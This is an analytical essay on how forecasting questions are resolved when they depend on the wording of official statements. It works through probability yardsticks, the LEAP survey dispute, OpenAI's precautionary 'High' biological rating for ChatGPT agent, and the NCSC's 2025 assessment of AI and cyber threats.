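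A change in the forecaster's own opinion of body X usually moves the forecast by less than that. With the phrase set at 0.01, even a drastic change, such as becoming certain that body X will write "likely" whenever it gives odds, raises her forecast by only about 14 points, from 27% to 41%. Someone who sees the forecast rise by that much on one question, or differ by that much between two, needs to read the table of values before concluding anything about AI.

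Annulment removes the phrase from the calculation. An annulled question doesn't affect the forecaster's score, so she should report what she would expect if body X does give odds. Her forecasts return to 20% and 45%. This avoids inventing a probability for the phrase, but her forecasts no longer show that she sees about a two-in-five chance of body X saying nothing definite.

A better solution is to use a multiple-choice question that asks for the probability of each wording. In this example the forecaster would report 40% for "cannot be ruled out", 30% for "unlikely", 18% for "roughly even chance" and 12% for "likely". Readers can then add up the relevant terms to get a threshold forecast, or assign their own values to the terms to get an average. This approach takes forecasters more work, and in a small market each answer may attract few traders.

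### When the fractional forecast equals the probability of uplift

People who read a forecast about body X's report mostly want to know about uplift. The probability of uplift is the sum, over all the terms that body X might use, of the chance of that term multiplied by the chance that uplift exists if body X uses it. The fractional forecast is the same sum with the table's values in place of the second set of chances. The two are therefore equal if body X is well calibrated and the midpoints are right, so that, for instance, things it calls "unlikely" turn out to be true 32.5% of the time. (They can also be equal by luck, when errors cancel.)

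Witkowski and colleagues prove a general version of this for forecasts scored against a stand-in number, such as an average of other people's forecasts, when the real outcome isn't available yet. Under the squared score, a forecaster does best by reporting the event's probability if and only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it equals that probability on average, even if individual values are too high or too low.

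They also tried it on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 geopolitical questions. Their stand-in was the crowd's average forecast, pushed further towards 0 or 1. Scores against this stand-in predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did. This supports using stand-ins to find good forecasters over many questions. It is much weaker support for reading one settlement value as the probability of one event, because errors can't average out over a single report about uplift.

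Wide bands can make the equality fail. In the example, the average is 34.5% if body X's estimates are all at the bottom of their bands and 55% if they are all at the top. The fractional forecast is about 45% in both cases because the table contains only midpoints.

Cautious authors can cause a larger error. Suppose body X always writes one term lower than its evidence supports, so that "unlikely" corresponds to 50%, "roughly even chance" to 67.5% and "likely" to 87.5%. The probability of uplift is then about 63%, but the best threshold forecast is still 20%. Caution that pulls estimates towards the middle causes a smaller error. If uplift exists 20% of the time when body X writes "unlikely" and 80% of the time when it writes "likely", its probability is 41%, close to the fractional forecast, because the errors partly offset each other. The Canadian intelligence analysts erred in this milder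 way, but body X might not.

Resolvers also make mistakes. Suppose a resolver gets one in twenty Yes-or-No questions backwards, which is roughly the overall error rate that a human check found for the automated system by Bosse and colleagues. A forecaster who expects this should raise a forecast of 20% only to 23%. But if she thinks there is a 2% chance that body X will write "likely", she should report about 7%, most of which comes from the chance that the resolver makes a mistake. Low forecasts on statement questions are therefore poor evidence about rare dangers.

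### The dispute over the LEAP survey

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how easily a forecast of what experts will say can turn into a forecast of what will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results from the panel, known as LEAP, in November 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

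The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that respondents had predicted a share of votes. By early December the institute was instead reporting that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

The share of panellists an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability she gives rapid progress. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid and 20% if it had been slower. She should then expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who expected a 23% share would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she thought the panel would be unanimous and correct, an expected share of 23% would mean a 23%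 chance of rapid progress.

The institute planned to score this question by squared error, so 36% was the right answer for the expert in the example. But a respondent with the same beliefs who hadn't thought about scoring might have given the most likely share, 20%, or the 23% chance of rapid progress. At least one respondent later said he had misread the question. The published average probably mixes several kinds of answer, and rewording the report can't separate them now.

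Critics also argued that a vote share can't reveal a probability at all. Every expert will agree afterwards on whether a volcano erupted, so a respondent who thinks an eruption 51% likely should predict that 100% of experts will report one. That is correct if she is predicting the most likely share, but under squared error she does best by answering 51%, which is her probability. The method can therefore work if the event is unmistakable and the respondent understands the scoring. But the LEAP question's three long scenarios overlapped in places, and reasonable panellists could easily disagree about which one fitted best.

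The researchers had good reasons for asking about the panel. The forecasts can't be scored unless somebody judges in 2030 which scenario came closest, and a panel's judgment is more trustworthy than one person's. An expert who would call almost any outcome "rapid" can still make a useful prediction about his colleagues. The researchers also made the fair point that this was only one of many questions.

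One of them defended presenting the answers as probabilities by citing Witkowski and colleagues and an earlier experiment, reported in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Forecasters in that experiment who were rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that had neither incentive. This is good evidence that predicting other forecasters' answers can produce accurate forecasts. But those forecasters were predicting other people's forecasts of an outcome, whereas LEAP's respondents were predicting how many people would later put an outcome in a certain category. If 23% of people voted for "rapid" in 2030, that would not mean that any of them thought there was a 23% chance that progress had been rapid.

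Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that their method encourages a forecaster to report something other than her beliefs when she expects her colleagues to be biased or knows something they don't. Both problems apply to body X. If she has seen an unpublished laboratory result that body X will not see before publishing its report, she should use it to forecast uplift but ignore it when forecasting the report.

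A later survey from the same institute still treats a forecast of what experts will judge as a forecast of what will happen. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked respondents which of three similar scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best match for AI in 2030. The paper reports economists' average answer for the rapid scenario, 14.0%, as the probability that this scenario most closely describes the real world. That is correct only if the economists expected the panel's errors to be negligible or to cancel out.

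One of LEAP's critics suggested asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for a scorable prediction about the panel. In the running example, forecasters would give the probability that AI provides novices with meaningful uplift, which may never be scored, and the probability that body X will say it does. A large gap between the two would show that they don't expect the report to settle whether AI provides that uplift.

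### When money depends on the wording

So far the forecaster has assumed that the question doesn't affect body X's choice of words. This may be wrong if the authors know about the question, particularly if they can bet on it.

Suppose an author of the report holds 10,000 Yes shares, each of which pays up to $1. With a threshold at "likely", changing "roughly even chance" to "likely" raises the payout from nothing to $10,000. Under fractional resolution with midpoint values, the same change adds $1,750. Fractional resolution reduces the incentive to make this edit, but it also rewards a change from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", which adds nothing under the threshold rule.

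A table that assigns 0.01 to "cannot be ruled out" gives the author a stronger incentive to choose wording for profit. If an event has a 30% chance, both "unlikely" and "cannot be ruled out" are true, and an editor might accept either. The author earns an extra $3,150 by choosing "unlikely", without writing anything false. If a threshold question resolves No on statements of bare possibility, the choice between these two phrases doesn't change the payout.

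Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2016 model by Chakraborty and Das in which two traders bet on an event and then vote on its outcome. LEAP has a mild form of this conflict of interest if the people who made the forecasts also vote in 2030, though in a panel of 300 one vote changes the share by only a third of a percentage point. A question resolved by a report's wording is more vulnerable, because a single drafter may control the sentence that decides it.

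Publicity, like money, can influence the wording body X chooses. If its editors know that "likely" will produce headlines about a question resolving Yes, they may choose "roughly even chance" to avoid the attention or "likely" to attract it. A forecaster has to allow for this, which makes her forecast even less informative about uplift.

A question writer can reduce the problem by using a site without real money and barring body X's staff and reviewers from taking part. Closing the question before the final draft stops people from trading on wording they have seen, but an author who bought shares earlier can still profit by choosing the words.

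## Two tests on OpenAI's "High" biological rating and a UK cyber assessment

Two documents from 2025 show how these rules apply to real wording. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated the model as High in biological and chemical capability, but gave no probability that it had reached that level. Two months earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of AI and cyber attacks that uses calibrated terms almost throughout. Both documents are hard for a resolver to use, for different reasons.

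### The survey question about OpenAI's rating

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with a pre-mitigation score of High or above on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. A pre-mitigation score rates a model before its developer adds safeguards. OpenAI's CBRN rating was then Medium, and the median forecast for a rise to High was 30%.

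The scores came from a policy that OpenAI had adopted in 2023. Under that policy, a model was High on CBRN if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to create a CBRN threat. The survey's organisers were therefore relying on OpenAI's formal ratings and should not have had to interpret hedged statements. This worked for two related questions about whether OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy would rise from Low to Medium. Both resolved Yes because OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini models reached Medium before the policy changed.

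The CBRN question was still open in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the policy. The new policy has a category for biological and chemical capability instead of a category for CBRN risk.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The survey closes with a median forecast of 30% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI replaces its 2023 policy |
| 8 May 2025 | The organisers announce that the CBRN question will resolve Ambiguous |
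| 8 July 2025 | A copy of the question on Metaculus stands at 40% |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry |
| After the end of 2025 | The organisers resolve the question Yes |
| 16 July 2026 | The Metaculus copy is still unresolved, at 10% |

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) attributed the May decision to a change in how OpenAI tracked CBRN risk. They noted that OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High under the new policy either.

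Ten weeks later, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT Agent launch as High and activating the matching safeguards. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High. It also warned that OpenAI's tests gave only a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI labelled the classification as precautionary more clearly than developers often do.

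### From Ambiguous to Yes

The organisers nevertheless resolved the question Yes, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with them. Eli Lifland, one of the three who had announced the opposite in May, wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he was in charge of the resolution decisions. The organisers may have reasoned as Epoch AI did. Epoch AI quotes the 2023 definition of High and judges that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, "seems to have met this bar". A fourth question, about persuasion, resolved N/A because OpenAI had dropped that category.

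To resolve the question Yes based on OpenAI's own statements, a resolver has to accept that High means the same under the new policy as under the old one, and that treating a model as High amounts to reporting a score of High.

OpenAI's wording supports the match between the policies. While the 2023 policy was still in force, the company wrote that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and that this would cross its High threshold. It described the new threshold in nearly the same way in July. The capability rating also resembles a pre-mitigation score, since OpenAI's test methods included training "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse dangerous requests. But the 2023 definition required help that *enabled* a person with basic training to create a threat, and a model can help someone meaningfully without enabling them to succeed.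 A model could therefore be High under the new policy and Medium under the old one.

It is harder to accept that "treated as High" means "reported as having a score of High", because OpenAI had said in the same paragraph that it lacked definitive evidence. Descriptions of later models don't obviously clarify the phrase. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists GPT-5 as "treated as High capability". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. The phrase has since become routine. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model it was "treating as High capability" in biology and chemistry, and a reader can't tell from those words whether the company still had the doubts it had expressed about ChatGPT agent.

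Annulment seems the better resolution. The facts were clear, but the question's writers had not provided for a new policy or a precaution, and Metaculus annuls questions in that situation. The case for Yes is that annulment would have left unscored the most important thing OpenAI did about biological risk that year. A forecaster who said 90% in January had foreseen it and deserved some credit.

The decision affected people's scores. Under the Brier score, a 30% forecast receives a penalty of 0.49 if the answer is Yes and 0.09 if it is No, and annulling the question removes the penalty from the total. The survey had a public leaderboard, and Lifland stayed anonymous on it because he was making these decisions. Participants also used the results to judge their own forecasting. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had done fine on the questions about OpenAI's ratings.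 Nobody had relied on the May announcement when forecasting, because the survey had closed in January.

Epoch AI suggests that the median forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much language models could help non-experts. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to produce truly new threats, and they had not expected much help for novices either. Epoch AI also cites a separate study in which leading forecasters and biology experts made the same mistake, so the conclusion may well be right. But the Yes resolution adds little support, because OpenAI acted without establishing that models could provide that help. Respondents who were right about the biology but underestimated OpenAI's caution would have scored just as badly.

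### The copies on other sites

Metaculus's version of the question had nine forecasters in July 2025 and was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026. More than six months after that date, Metaculus still listed it as unresolved, with a forecast of 10%. Its versions about cybersecurity and model autonomy had both resolved Yes, and the one about model autonomy had only six forecasters.

The fall from 40% to 10% is odd, because OpenAI's behaviour in between should have made a Yes more likely. A month before ChatGPT agent appeared, Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its future models to carry a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development. If the forecasters had counted the July announcement, they should have gone close to 100%. They may have required a score under the 2023 policy, though OpenAI no longer issued such scores, or decided that a precaution did not count. With only nine forecasters,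 one or two changing their minds could also explain much of the fall.

Another market, Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first by* an LLM, avoids the change of policy by keeping the definitions from December 2023. It was still open in April 2026. Traders gave 17% to the threshold at which an undergraduate with an introductory course could create a known CBRN threat. That is the chance that models reach this threshold before the others, so it is a poor guide to whether they will reach it at all. But if the market's creator had agreed with Epoch AI about GPT-5.2, he would have had good reason to resolve the market, unless he thought models had reached another threshold first.

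Keeping the definitions fixed also keeps their faults. One trader on Manifold complained that the policy didn't say whether somebody would have to prove the threat with ordinary laboratory equipment or whether a printed list of steps from the AI would be enough. Another thought the threshold for experts would make sense if an expert had to build something new and then say it would have been impossible without the model, a test that nobody could responsibly run.

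### The four rules on ChatGPT agent

The table shows how each rule would resolve the survey question if OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent were the only evidence.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal act, 2023 policy only | No | OpenAI gave no score under that policy |
| Formal act, later policies included, precautions count | Yes | OpenAI treated the model as High |
| Formal act, later policies included, precautions don't count | No | OpenAI made no finding that the model was High |
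| Threshold at "likely" | No | The statement contains no probability |
| Fraction from a table of terms | No value, so the default applies | OpenAI gave no odds to convert |
| Panel with a codebook | Whatever the codebook assigns to precautions | Readers would easily agree on the category |

The panel would have less to do than usual, since OpenAI itself used the word "precautionary". The question had no rule for precautionary ratings, and even three careful readers can't supply one without deciding policy on behalf of the question's author.

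OpenAI had not said that the chance was even, so its statement did not support resolving the question at 0.5. That fractional resolution would have looked like a sensible compromise, and it would have lowered the median respondent's Brier score from 0.49 to 0.04.

The missing rule about precautions can change a forecast more than anything known about the model. Suppose that in early July 2025 a forecaster saw a 20% chance that OpenAI would make a definite finding of High by the end of the year, a 60% chance that it would only take a precaution, and a 20% chance that it would do neither. She should report 80% if precautions count as Yes and 20% if they count as No. If a precaution would annul the question, she should consider only the other two cases and report 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. The Metaculus forecast of 40% that month is consistent with many combinations of beliefs about OpenAI and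 guesses about the rules.

The question's writers could have asked about the two acts separately:

- "Will OpenAI announce by 31 December 2025 that it is treating a model as High in biological or CBRN risk, under whichever policy is then in force, as a precaution or otherwise?"
- "Will OpenAI state by 31 December 2025 that a model has reached its High threshold for biological or CBRN risk? Treating a model as High as a precaution does not count."

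The question about treatment resolves Yes on 17 July because of the ChatGPT agent announcement, which leaves the question about a finding open. Neither outcome requires judging what the model can do.

### The NCSC assessment

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* appeared on 7 May 2025 and builds on an assessment from January 2024. It draws on classified intelligence as well as public material, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. The NCSC says it uses the UK probability yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". It prints the yardstick's ranges as an image, so a program that extracts only the text will need to get the numbers from another source.

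The NCSC assessment is close to ideal for a statement question because nobody would need to guess how worried its authors were. If someone had asked in April 2025 whether the NCSC would call fully automated advanced attacks "likely" or stronger, the answer would have been No, because the assessment calls them "unlikely". Under fractional resolution, the question would settle at 30%, the midpoint of the yardstick's range for "unlikely" (about 25–35%).

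Some sentences are still hard to interpret. The NCSC writes that skilled criminals will "highly likely" work on getting around AI safeguards so that they can sell AI tools as a service, and then that this "will uplift (from a low base) novice cyber criminals". Because "this" refers to the services, it seems fairer to carry over the 80–90% from the first statement than to treat the uplift as unhedged. A threshold question resolves Yes on either reading, but a fractional question resolves at 0.85 if the probability carries over and at 1 if it doesn't.

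The judgment on automated attacks has a similar problem. The NCSC calls them "unlikely", which means a chance of about 30%, but immediately adds that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which taken literally rules them out. A resolver should rely on the sentence that uses the calibrated term.

The key judgements at the front can also differ from the main text. In the key judgements, there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that don't, "making cyber security at scale increasingly important". In the main text, AI is only "likely" to make cyber security at scale increasingly important. A question about this growing importance with a threshold at "highly likely" would resolve Yes on the key judgements and No on the main text, unless the resolver decided that "almost certainly" applies only to the divide and not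 to its consequence.

A resolver also has to notice when "likely" is an ordinary word. The NCSC's definition of zero-days, which are software flaws without a fix, describes them as "likely unknown", and it would be a mistake to read that as a 55–75% chance.

### Five judgments as event questions

Checking whether the NCSC was right means checking whether the events happened, and the wording causes more trouble here. The table turns five of the NCSC's judgments into questions that run to the end of 2027.

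| Judgment | Term and range | Possible question | Can it resolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make elements of cyber intrusion "more effective and efficient" | Almost certainly, about 95% or more | Will AI make intrusions more effective? | No, because nothing defines or measures "effective" |
| AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certainly, about 95% or more | Will the median time in a named dataset be shorter in 2027 than in 2024? | Yes, but the answer won't show that AI was the cause |
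| Companies that sell intrusion tools will build AI into them | Almost certainly, about 95% or more | Will at least one such company offer a tool that uses AI? | Yes, on a single documented product |
| AI-enabled tools will give more state and non-state actors access to intrusion capability | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Will the NCSC identify five groups that have gained such tools since May 2025? | Yes, but the answer depends on what the NCSC publishes |
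| Someone will develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Will such an attack occur? | Not until the writer defines "advanced" and "fully automated" |

The judgment about effectiveness fails completely because resolvers can apply different standards. One might say Yes at once because AI helps an attacker write better phishing emails, while another might look for higher losses across the economy, which would require years of data and some way to separate AI's effect from other causes. The NCSC also predicts an increase in the "frequency and intensity" of threats. Frequency at least suggests a count, although victims don't report every attack.

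The judgment about disclosure makes a much better forecasting question because it concerns a measurable quantity, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. The NCSC gives a rough starting point, saying this interval has already shrunk to days. A question writer still has to choose a dataset and say whether the median covers all flaws or only exploited ones. If attackers never exploit most flaws, the median across all of them is undefined.

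Once a forecaster makes the event precise, the NCSC's probability no longer applies to it. The NCSC gave a probability of 80–90% that AI tools would reach more actors, but gave none for the NCSC publicly naming five new groups, which could be quite improbable even if hundreds of groups had the tools. The forecaster can infer only an upper limit. If the precise event can't happen without the broad one, its probability should be no more than about 90%, and she has to estimate how far below that it falls.

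Vagueness also makes high probabilities easy to defend. The NCSC's key judgements contain seven yardstick terms, and five of them are "almost certainly". Few people would dispute that AI will make some part of some intrusions more efficient. The assessment's "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 is equally easy to defend, since access would not be universal if even one organisation lacked it. A minister would learn very little about the analysts' skill from a record of such judgements, even though the record would look excellent.

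One conditional judgment is hard to interpret even with the yardstick. The NCSC sees a "realistic possibility", meaning a chance of 40% to just under 50%, that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in defences. If attackers improve and defences stay the same, greater vulnerability would seem to follow almost automatically, so a figure below 50% suggests that the NCSC meant something more serious, which it doesn't explain. A resolver would also have to annul the question if defences improved fast enough, and the assessment gives no test for that.

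The deadline is also ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean up to the start of 2027 or up to its end, and this technology changes so quickly that the extra year could easily change the answer.

### "Unlikely to 2027" and the evidence by late 2026

The judgment on automated attacks is the boldest in the assessment and the only one that uses "unlikely". "Advanced" could describe the technique, the target or the attacker. "Development" could mean building a system able to carry out such attacks, or using it. A government could build such a system in secret, so the event could happen without any resolver knowing.

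In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, at which a model can attack well-protected systems largely on its own. Whether this announcement resolves the question as Yes depends heavily on these choices. If "development" means having the capability, and a developer's own statement is enough, the case for Yes is strong. If the question requires a real attack without human involvement, the announcement doesn't settle it, because the attack chains OpenAI described were tests in which experts worked with Astra.

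A question about capability could instead name an outside tester. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated leading AI systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results. The institute's future results could resolve a question about what models can do on a given set of tests. They would not resolve the judgment about wider access, because that concerns how many criminals use the models.

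Even if a resolver concluded that a fully automated, advanced attack had happened by the end of 2027, that would not make "unlikely" an error. Events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. If the NCSC made ten independent judgments of this kind, the chance that none of the events happened would be only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An analyst whose "unlikely" events never happen is using a word that implies too high a probability.

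The outcome would still be some evidence. If a rival analyst had put the chance at 60%, the event would have been twice as probable on her view as on the NCSC's, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour her by two to one. A failed "almost certainly" would be much stronger evidence. If the NCSC had said 95% and the rival 70%, a non-event would be six times as probable on the rival's view. But the "almost certainly" judgments are mostly the vague ones, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that AI had failed to make intrusions "more effective".

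A forecaster who mainly wants to follow official opinion can avoid defining "advanced" by asking about a later assessment, such as "Will the next NCSC assessment of AI and cyber attacks call fully automated advanced attacks a realistic possibility or stronger?" The yardstick makes this question simple to resolve if the NCSC assesses the same event again. If the NCSC writes about "largely automated" attacks instead, the resolver will need a rule for the changed wording, just as the survey's organisers needed one for OpenAI's new policy.

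### What a calibrated term would have changed

OpenAI could have written that there was "a realistic possibility (40–50%)" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Readers would have known that the company considered this slightly less likely than not. A threshold question would have resolved No for a stated reason, and a fractional one could have resolved at 45%, the midpoint of the range, without anyone inventing a number. But two experts could still have disagreed about what counted as meaningful help, and the organisers would have had to decide whether a "High" rating under the new policy was equivalent to one under the old policy.

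The NCSC assessment uses numerical probabilities but, unlike OpenAI's rating, isn't tied to an observable act on a known date. Anyone can check that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July 2025. No comparable event will show that AI tools have reached "an expanded range" of actors, and using the yardstick to assign a probability doesn't change that.

A resolver needs a judgment that defines the event as well as giving its probability. The NCSC could have written, for instance, that an AI system was unlikely (25–35%) to break into a company's network through a previously unknown flaw and steal data by 31 December 2027, with no human instruction after somebody chose the target. Investigators might still argue about whether a person had stepped in during the attack, but logs and witnesses can help settle that, and nobody would have to argue about the meaning of "advanced".
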